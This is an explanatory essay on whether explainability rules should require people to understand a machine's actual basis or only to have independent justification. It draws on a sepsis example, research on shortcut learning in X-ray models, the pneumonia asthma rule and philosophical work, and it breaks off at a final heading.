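# Direct and indirect explainability: what a human must understand before acting on a machine's recommendation

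## What are the two readings of an explainability requirement?

An explainability requirement is a rule that a machine's recommendation must be explainable to the person who acts on it. Lawmakers often want this of software that advises people such as doctors and loan officers but leaves the decision to them. "Explainable" can be read in two ways. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) quotes a definition of an explanation as an account that makes something clear, or "a reason or justification given for an action or belief". A report of how the machine reached its output fits the first part of this definition, and a good argument for following the output fits the second. A person can have either without the other. European legislators have not settled which they want. Neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act defines "explanation", as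 *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Suppose a hospital uses a system that checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics for probable cases. It recommends them for a man on a surgical ward because of the code for his ward in his record. That code is associated with sepsis in the hospital's past records because staff used to send the sickest patients there. The doctor on duty doesn't know this. She examines the man and finds a fever, low blood pressure and a raised level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Those signs support antibiotics on ordinary medical grounds, and she prescribes them.

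If the hospital's rule demands that she understand why the system recommended antibiotics, she has broken it. If it demands that she be able to defend giving them, she has kept it. Stated more exactly, the two demands are these:

- **Direct reading:** a person may act on a recommendation only if she understands its basis, meaning the inputs and internal computation that in fact produced it.
- **Indirect reading:** a person may act on a recommendation only if she can justify the action on independent grounds, meaning reasons that would stand if the machine had recommended nothing.

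Each reading has a simple test. We can test whether the doctor has independent grounds by removing the recommendation from the chart and checking whether she can still justify antibiotics, which she can. We can test whether she understands the basis of the recommendation by asking her what would have changed the output. If she understood it, she could predict that the alert would disappear if porters moved the man to another ward, but would stay if his lactate fell to normal.

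The direct reading requires an account that is both accurate and intelligible. Rosenfeld and Richardson call these qualities faithfulness and explicitness. They write *L* for the machine's algorithm and *I* for the representation of its logic that the user gets. Faithfulness is the degree to which the logic in *I* resembles the logic in *L*, and explicitness is how readily the intended user can understand *I*. A doctor could not use a printout of every number inside the sepsis system, even though it would be perfectly faithful. A message reading "high lactate" would be perfectly explicit and also plausible, meaning that people would find it convincing, but it would not be faithful because in this case it is false.

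The direct reading requires only a partial explanation, though. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, finds that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they accept one or two causes that made the difference. The doctor would need to know why the system recommended antibiotics rather than further observation, and "because of the ward code" would be a sufficient answer.

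### Four combinations

The case has four versions, because the doctor may or may not understand the basis and, separately, may or may not have independent grounds. The ward code drives the output in all four.

| | Independent grounds available | No independent grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Basis understood** | The hospital's data team has told the doctor about the ward code. The patient has fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate. She meets both readings. | She knows about the ward code. The patient's temperature, blood pressure and lactate are normal. She meets only the direct reading. |
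| **Basis not understood** | The original case: she knows nothing of the ward code, and the signs are there. She meets only the indirect reading. | She knows nothing of the ward code, and the signs are absent. If she prescribes, it is because the system recommended it. She meets neither reading. |

The doctor who knows about the ward code and finds nothing wrong with her patient fully satisfies the direct reading, but she has no reason to prescribe because she understands that the recommendation is worthless. The direct reading can therefore only be a necessary condition for acting, since understanding a bad basis for a recommendation doesn't justify following it.

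The top row changes if the output has a medically sound basis. Suppose the output had rested on a slow overnight rise in the patient's heart rate that no one had noticed, and the system displayed this accurately. The doctor opens the chart, sees the rise and judges it a sign of infection. Although she would not have looked without the alert, the rise is an independent ground for antibiotics because it supports giving them whether or not a machine has recommended them. A faithful explanation of a medically sound basis therefore tends to give the doctor independent grounds as well. When the basis is something like the ward code, or a statistical pattern with no known medical meaning, a faithful explanation does not provide such grounds, so it can satisfy one reading without satisfying the other.

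### A case someone could make, and a case the doctor has

The phrase "can justify" is imprecise. A weak version of the indirect reading requires only that somebody could make a case for the action from the facts available, while a strong version requires the person who acts to have that case and act on it.

Suppose the doctor is at the end of a long shift and accepts the recommendation without opening the chart. The lactate result is in the file, so an auditor who reads it a week later can defend the prescription, and the weak version is satisfied. The strong version is not satisfied, because it requires the doctor to have acted on that result. A person acts on a ground only if she would have hesitated without it, and this doctor would have accepted the same recommendation for a patient with normal lactate.

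The weak version is practical because an auditor can check it from the records without asking what anyone was thinking. It is also easy to abuse. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company tells applicants that it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Those reasons are respectable, but they may have had nothing to do with a filter that uses addresses to keep out poorer or ethnic-minority candidates. The framework that Tajouri and colleagues propose allows a justification to appeal to a norm that played no part in the algorithm's design, and they accept that this leaves room for strategic use.

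A doctor can do something similar in good faith. After accepting the alert, she looks through the chart for support, and a sick patient's chart usually contains some. If she would have found support even for a mistaken alert, her explanation is a rationalisation and does not protect the patient. A rule that required only the weak version would require nothing of the human at the moment of decision, so the strong version is the serious alternative to the direct reading.

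### "The system is right 95% of the time"

The doctor might instead answer that 95% of the system's recommendations proved correct in tests. This track record satisfies neither reading. It doesn't identify any input or step of the computation, so she learns nothing from it about the basis of this recommendation. It also isn't an independent ground for prescribing, because the 95% figure would give her no reason to prescribe anything if the machine had recommended nothing.

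The 95% accuracy figure is also the same for every patient, so it doesn't show which five recommendations in a hundred are mistaken. A system can also reach that accuracy on a thoroughly bad basis. If it relies on the ward code, it might be 95% accurate for years while the hospital keeps sending its sickest patients to the same ward, then lose that accuracy the week the hospital reorganises its beds.

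Miller reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation of why something happened unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself. This finding is about what people accept as an explanation, not whether a track record is a good enough reason to act. It may sometimes be, particularly when no one has time to check. But a rule that lets a person act on a track record alone is not an explainability requirement on either reading.

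### Why the basis of a learned model is hard to state

Nobody at the hospital decided that the ward code should count. The sepsis system is a learned model, a program whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. It starts as a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. Developers supply past patient records, each marked with whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. A training procedure runs the formula on a record, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model is the formula with the numbers it has after a vast number of these repetitions.

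The developers chose the records and the training procedure, but not what the model's numbers would end up tracking. Training favours whatever brings the output closer to the known answers, so a field that merely correlates with sepsis in the old records can serve as well as lactate does. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it.

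In a small model, a shortcut is easy to see. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a credit score that equals −0.2 times income, −0.3 times credit history and +0.5 times recent defaults. The bank refuses the loan if the score passes a threshold. Anyone can read off what counts and in which direction, and a large weight on an applicant's postcode would stand out. A deep neural network may have millions or billions of numbers, in layers that each feed the next. The influence of the ward code is spread over many of them, and its size can depend on everything else in the record. An engineer can list every multiplication that led to the recommendation and still be unable to tell what it rested on, because nobody wrote the basis in terms a person could use. In a chapter for general readers, Miller likewise contrasts handcrafted statistical models, which use concepts people can relate to, with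 learned models, which are "not designed for human consumption".

A model's complexity affects the indirect reading less than one might expect. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, observe that decision makers can understand a simple model and so justify its results to shareholders and regulators, but can't do this with deep networks. That is true when the justification depends on understanding the model. The sepsis doctor justifies her decision by what she observes at the bedside, which is the same whether the model contains three numbers or three billion.

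### From rule traces to justifications

The distinction is much older than neural networks, and it arose from the opposite problem. In the expert systems of the 1970s, the basis for a recommendation was easy to obtain. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections, worked by applying explicit rules. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) recounts that it was one of the first systems to explain its actions. A user could ask "why" or "how", and the program answered from a trace, a record of the steps it had executed. Anyone who could follow the rules could satisfy the direct reading.

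Physicians wanted instead to know the medical reasons for a program's advice. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, worked with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with only a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run an early version and ask whatever occurred to them. One asked why the program called for a temporary reduction in the dose. The experimenter had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when blood calcium was above 10, but it couldn't explain why that was sensible, because the people who wrote the rule had not put the medical knowledge behind it into the program. Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

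He called the missing part justification, meaning an account of why a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. To supply it, he had a second program write the advisor. This automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller and smaller steps. It drew on a store of medical facts (raised calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking) and a store of general methods (if something makes a drug more dangerous, give less of it), and it recorded every step. When a physician asked why the system wanted to know the calcium level, XPLAIN used that record to explain the effect of raised calcium and the reason for a smaller dose. The justification was also a true account of how the rule was derived, so a physician who followed it was in a good position under both readings.

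Swartout objected to the shortcut of writing explanatory text in advance and attaching it to each part of the program, because the code and the text could then change independently. Generating explanations from the code itself prevents this.

Within a decade, other researchers had deliberately loosened the link between a system's explanation and its reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They held that a good explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge to support the result. Explaining became a separate problem-solving task, and Wick distinguishes the "line of reasoning" the system followed from the "line of explanation" a user receives. He suggests that the explainer could substitute a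 simpler strategy if the system's own is too complicated for the user. He argues that human experts do much the same. They do not remember every step by which they solved a problem, so when asked, they reconstruct a solution from partial memories and textbook knowledge.

A reconstructive explainer on the sepsis system could cite the fever, the blood pressure and the lactate, and leave out the ward code. The doctor would get an argument for the treatment, possibly a good one, that looks like an explanation of the recommendation. Once she has checked the signs herself, they give her independent grounds for treating. But she knows no more about the basis of the recommendation than she did before, and she may well think she knows it.

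*Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) later supplied the definitions that Miller adopts. Interpretability, which Miller equates with explainability, is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification "explains why a decision is good" and need not describe how the system actually reached it. In Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme, a justification likewise requires no connection between *I* and *L*, and no faithfulness. Philosophers draw a parallel distinction between motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act.

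The terms do not map perfectly onto the two readings. In this literature, a "justification" is usually offered to a person who has to accept a decision, such as a rejected applicant or a sceptical user, and Tajouri and colleagues judge its success by whether that person can find the reasons legitimate. The indirect reading requires the person making the decision to have good grounds for it, whether or not anyone finds them agreeable. It is understandable that researchers also conflate a faithful account of a decision's basis with a sound argument for the decision. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most work on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to let people assess whether a decision is justified, and both can seem to serve that purpose. But Miller writes that when designers want people to trust a system, they may come to value persuading a user that a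 decision is correct above conveying its true cause, and may prefer a less likely explanation because it is more convincing, even though the user wanted to understand the decision.

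## Why require a human to know the machine's actual basis?

The most familiar argument for the direct reading is that a model can give right answers for a bad reason, then give wrong ones when conditions change. The ward code in the sepsis example is fictional, but researchers have documented the same kind of fault in real systems.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients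 who were too ill to travel to the radiology department.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana set included only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval (0.885) is well below 0.931.

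Much of the network's AUC of 0.931 on the mixed images probably had nothing to do with lungs. When Zech and colleagues ignored the pictures and scored each image by the pneumonia rate at its institution, they got an AUC of 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It could do better on the mixture because many pairs in the mixture consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and a network that recognises the hospital will usually rank such a pair correctly. A second network identified the right institution for more than 99.9% of the images from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

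The researchers then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

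Early in the pandemic, developers of software to detect COVID-19 often took their X-rays of infected patients from one source and their X-rays of uninfected people from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore separated the two groups perfectly. In many studies the comparison images came from children aged one to five (*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, 2021), so a model could do well by telling children from adults. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The model lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

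Maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the markers between images of an infected and an uninfected patient. The infected patient's marker raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the uninfected patient's image about a millionfold, a bigger change than nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches produced. They concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from signs of the disease.

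In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still described shortcuts as a major reason why so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It said that the problem also occurs with other diseases and types of model, and that more data does not necessarily fix it.

### The asthma rule

A different kind of fault turned up in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. The project team also tried a program that produced readable rules, one of which was that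 patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a model that relied on this pattern would recommend sending asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

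The team assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, such as by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team therefore rejected the network and used logistic regression instead. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that a model with the asthma pattern would suit a health insurer, because an insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know how they would fare without it.

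A doctor who followed the indirect reading would catch the asthma error one patient at a time. She would need her own reasons for thinking an asthmatic patient was safe before sending him home, and she learned in training that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The doctor would not catch the hospital shortcut so easily, because her check can expose it only when it gives the wrong answer. Suppose the X-ray model flags an image mainly because it came from Mount Sinai, and the patient does have pneumonia. The doctor sees the cloudy patch on the lung, confirms the diagnosis, treats him correctly and counts the case as a success for the model. After a hundred such cases, she has good reason to trust the model and no reason to expect trouble when the hospital replaces its scanners.

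This is a weaker point against the indirect reading than it may seem. As long as the doctor really examines every image, the shortcut wastes her time but doesn't harm her patients. The danger is that she will check less carefully after a long run of agreement, and whether she does is a question about how people behave.

### Could testing find these faults instead?

Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes this position before arguing against it. Alex John London, who defends it, points out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that less accurate systems leave more patients undiagnosed. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) gives the example of a pill with an unknown mechanism. If the pill is proven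 safe and effective, and people know when to use it and when not to, nobody needs to explain how it works.

Zech and colleagues exposed the X-ray shortcuts through testing, without explaining any single output. They discovered the drop in Indiana and linked it to the difference in pneumonia rates. Developers can also look for shortcuts before they build a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that each test whether one irrelevant feature separates a dataset's positive images from its negative ones. Tests with these models showed differences in sharpness and contrast in an early public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

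A detector can only find the kind of difference it was built to find, and people don't always think of the right one to look for. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two sets of images apart with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

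Tests at new hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works at both the original hospitals and the new ones. DeGrave and colleagues showed that neural networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well at both. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a model could rely on sex and still pass the test.

The asthma rule would be especially hard to find by testing. Records from any hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care would show that they die less often, so the model would score well for predicting this. Cheon's comparison with pills fails here because researchers in a drug trial can compare patients who took the pill with similar patients who didn't. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care to collect better training data, and nobody could send asthmatics home at random to see how many died. A trial of the software itself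 might reveal the fault, but only after some asthmatics had been harmed.

Testing can therefore replace explanations for some faults but not all, which leaves the question of who needs the explanation. In the pneumonia project, the developers read the asthma rule, saw the danger and chose another model before the software reached any patient. A hidden fault is a good reason for somebody to understand a model before a hospital adopts it, but a much weaker reason for every doctor to understand every recommendation.

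### Contesting and repairing decisions

People also need to know the source of an error to challenge or fix it. Buijsman separates objections to the facts from objections to the reasoning. A loan applicant who suspects the bank has her income wrong needs only to see the data. If the data are right but she thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion, she needs to know how the bank reached it. Some researchers have proposed letting her suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal, which the bank could compare with its own. Buijsman objects that with an opaque system nobody is sure where the existing line runs, or why the new one would be better.

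The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, which in Buijsman's account of her 2022 argument rests on "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand the rules that apply to them so that they can plan how to meet them and hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. This understanding would matter even if explanations did not improve the decisions. General information about a system, such as its purpose and error rates, helps people object to its use, but not challenge a particular refusal.

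Both arguments are about the person who receives the decision, and she wants to contest the decision itself. If a loan officer refused her for reasons independent of the software, she needs to hear those reasons. The basis for the software's recommendation matters to her only if the recommendation influenced him. Buijsman largely accepts this, and recommends keeping the machine's output separate enough from the final decision that a person can explain the decision without mentioning the output.

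Repair is different, because there the model itself needs to change. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 1990s pneumonia records with a model that people can read and edit. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from a few pairs of features:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, and each *f* is a graph that a doctor can inspect. The asthma pattern reappeared as a single term that lowered the risk score. An expert could set that term to zero or make it positive without changing the others. The researchers also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had missed both patterns. The readable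 model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees.

Neural networks don't have terms that are so easy to edit. Even when developers know why a network fails, they can do little except retrain it on different data. Researchers have begun to alter the internal parts of networks that cause particular outputs, but the changes often have side effects, and Buijsman admits that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Some errors also need no explanation. When Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour. As with hidden faults, the developers are the ones who need to know the machine's basis in order to repair it, and they may never meet the patient or applicant.

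### Responsibility for acting on a recommendation

The argument from responsibility applies more directly to the person who acts. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the common philosophical view that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault is responsible for turning on the light, but not directly responsible for the electrocution.

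Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager whose hiring software recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. The software is biased against Black women, but a watchdog has accredited it and Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. He follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way to know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't to blame for the discrimination. If the developers couldn't have foreseen it either, April has nobody she can fairly hold responsible. If Herbert could see that the recommendation was based on her race and sex, he would know that following it meant discriminating against her. If he could see that it was based on her college, hobbies and postcode, he would at least have reason to suspect bias.

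It isn't clear, though, that Herbert needs to know the software's basis. He may need only his own reasons for rejecting April, and in this story he has none. He rejects her because the software recommended it, which the strong version of the indirect reading already forbids. If he had compared the applications himself and found that April lacked essential experience, he could answer for the rejection whatever the software's output was based on. But if he searched her file for weaknesses only because the software had ranked her low, he would be passing on its bias and rationalising it, and knowing the basis could have warned him.

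Cheon similarly asks how a doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis of skin cancer without knowing how it arose can answer for it to her patient. In practice, the doctor could order a biopsy and use the result to answer for the diagnosis.

A second version of Herbert's story is harder for the indirect reading. Herbert has read the applications and placed April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language, but the software leaves her out of its top three. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. He can't tell which, so he can't weigh its ranking against his own, and Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice will be arbitrary either way. They argue that any unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert already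 agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own, and that he has no responsible way to use it when it could change his mind for the better.

They concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, if the software has clearly done better than Herbert in the past. In hiring it often can't, because a company rarely finds out whether it chose the best applicant. Still, "arbitrary" seems too strong a word for keeping April on the list for the reasons Herbert has, since he can state those reasons and take the blame if they prove poor. But he loses the chance to learn from the software when it is right.

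Explanations may also lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system which appears to give reasons for its decisions looks more like an agent, so people may blame it and overlook its developers. An explanation can also give people affected by a decision the false impression that they could have controlled it. Developers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility. The argument rests mostly on earlier research into how people blame machines, rather than on measurements of what explanations do, and it covers only explanations that a system generates after a decision. Lima and colleagues favour models that people can understand from the start, which would also serve the direct reading better.

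### New evidence, or the same evidence twice

Knowing the basis would also tell the doctor whether a recommendation adds to her evidence or repeats what she has already used. Suppose she puts the chance of sepsis at 20% before she sees the lactate result, and raised lactate is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it. As odds, 20% is 1 to 4. A raised result multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. Then the system recommends antibiotics. Tests have shown that its alerts are also four times as common in patients with sepsis. If she multiplies by four again, she gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

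Whether she should do this depends on what the alert rests on. If *S* stands for sepsis, *L* for raised lactate and *A* for the alert, the correct calculation is:

odds of *S* given *L* and *A* = prior odds × P(*L* | *S*) / P(*L* | not *S*) × P(*A* | *L*, *S*) / P(*A* | *L*, not *S*)

The last fraction compares how often the alert appears in raised-lactate patients with sepsis and in those without it. If the alert rests on signs that are unrelated to lactate apart from their shared link to sepsis, the fraction is 4 and the chance of sepsis is 80%. If raised lactate always triggers the alert and nothing else does, every patient in the comparison has an alert, so the fraction is 1 and the chance of sepsis is still 50%. The alert has the same track record in both cases, so the doctor can't tell from it which figure is right.

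Some real models base their predictions partly on doctors' own judgements. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia records, a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model treated zero as a sign of low risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. A doctor who skipped the test for that reason and was then reassured by a low risk score would be counting her own impression twice. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube will identify a collapsed lung that a doctor has already diagnosed, but may miss the same condition in a new patient who has no tube yet.

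Baum and colleagues mention the opposite difficulty, in which the human and the machine have different pieces of the evidence. A recommendation may be the best possible given the system's information, while the human knows a further fact that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation to be terrible. She can't combine them without knowing what information the system used.

A full account of the basis may be more than the sepsis doctor needs. Buijsman reports a suggestion by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that people can combine their judgement with a machine's if they know which features it considered. That would help the doctor if lactate were not among the inputs. But if it is, she still doesn't know whether it made any difference for this patient. For an X-ray model, the list of features would contain only the image, which includes the scanner's traces as well as the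 lungs. A hospital could instead estimate the last fraction from its records, by counting alerts among patients with raised lactate. This works for a laboratory result, but the records may not contain a doctor's impression that a patient looks ill.

The doctor can avoid counting anything twice by following the indirect reading strictly and giving the alert no weight as evidence. She then decides using her original estimate of 50%. But if the alert was based on a slow rise in heart rate that she had overlooked, the right estimate might have been 80%, and she will reach it only if the alert prompts her to find the rise herself.

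## Why might a justification of the decision be enough?

The case for the indirect reading starts with what the patient needs. The man on the surgical ward needs antibiotics because he has an infection, and they will work equally well whether the system recommended them because of his lactate or a ward code. If the doctor can show that the treatment is right, it isn't obvious how he would benefit from her knowing more about the software.

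Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, generalizes this thought. Companies, campaign groups and academics had been calling for AI to be "explicable", but he thinks the demand should apply to decisions rather than to the systems that make them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. She is the same child both times, so the need for an explanation must come from what she did and the harm it caused. In the same way, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network made it, but a move in a board game does not.

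Opaque software would then be acceptable for many tasks. If a bank's program wrongly flags a card payment as fraud, the customer is annoyed but can confirm the payment. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He holds that it can't cause harm, because the operators would have missed the same cases without it. But nobody can tell whether an output is harmless without knowing how people will use it. Operators might come to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, as Robbins partly acknowledges in a footnote. He also says that when software labels a mole "malignant", the consequence is only a biopsy, but a patient whose melanoma it labels harmless may never get a biopsy.

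But Robbins only partly supports the indirect reading. When a decision can do harm, he wants to know which considerations contributed to it. He imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may be the best available, and so justified, but nobody should take that player's advice about the next one. Software might likewise label a man dangerous because of his race, and the man might really be dangerous. Robbins concludes that we can't assess such a label just by asking whether it was correct. He would keep machine learning away from decisions that need an explanation. Under the indirect reading, the machine may still make recommendations, but the person who acts must have reasons of her own.

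### If people know the reasons, why use a machine?

Robbins bases his remedy on what he calls a catch-22. Suppose a bank's software explains each of its loan decisions. The explanations are useful only if a loan officer can tell acceptable considerations, such as a low ratio of debt to savings, from unacceptable ones, such as the applicant's height. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, its programmers can write them into ordinary software, and the bank doesn't need machine learning. The indirect reading seems to face the same problem, because a person who has independent grounds for everything she does could apparently manage without the machine.

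In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reply that people may know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students. A learned model could find that combination.

This is a good answer to Robbins, but it creates a difficulty for the indirect reading. Suppose the school marks both measures out of ten and the model combines them as follows:

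score = *w* × grades + (1 − *w*) × test

Ana has 8 for grades and 6 for the test, and Ben has 6 and 8. The model ranks Ana first if *w*, its weight on grades, is more than ½, and Ben first if it is less. An admissions officer can point to Ana's excellent grades, but she could equally point to Ben's excellent test result. To explain why the school preferred Ana, the officer can cite only the model's weight, which isn't a reason independent of the model. If Ana had done better on both measures, the officer could defend the ranking without knowing the weight, but then the officer wouldn't have needed the model. With only two measures, the school could publish the weight and check it against the results of past students, but it couldn't easily do that for a network with thousands of inputs.

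*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) gives a reply that better supports the indirect reading. People can often judge a decision without being able to write down the rules for making it. They can recognise a cat and tell whether someone drives well, but they struggle to define a cat or fully describe how they drive. Similarly, the sepsis doctor could recognise the slow rise in heart rate as a sign of infection once the alert pointed it out, but she couldn't have written a program to find such signs in every chart on the ward. The machine is useful to her because it finds signs she can then judge for herself.

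### Finding an answer and justifying it

Scientists already use opaque models in this way. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, where someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, where people assess the evidence for it. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network's opacity is harmless as long as scientists use its outputs only for discovery.

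One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot both by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, and some suspected a connection between the two. A team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a knot's geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed. The team then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and found that three of them mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved that for every knot *K* of a large class called hyperbolic knots:

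|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature and *c* is a constant. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope, and the limit depends on two other geometric properties of the knot, its volume and its injectivity radius. Anyone who doubts the theorem can check the proof, which doesn't depend on the network. Duede argues that the team didn't need to understand any of the network's basis to find the three inputs, because they could have found them more slowly by trying different combinations, and that the proof doesn't depend on how the inputs were found.

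The other case is predicting where aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than guessing, and a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs.

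The justification is weaker here than in the knot case, because agreement with a network is not evidence about earthquakes. If the network had learned a shortcut, quantities that matched its predictions would match the shortcut too. The revised theory has independent support only if it predicts real aftershocks and fits the rest of physics, and Duede says it does both.

He doesn't extend his argument to hospitals. He accepts that when a diagnosis is based on a model's output itself, the model's opacity can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified. The indirect reading would avoid this by having doctors treat every recommendation as a conjecture to test. But while mathematicians can leave an unproven conjecture open for years, a doctor who can't find independent grounds for antibiotics still has to decide tonight whether to give them, and withholding them can kill the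 patient.

### What moved the agent and what favours the act

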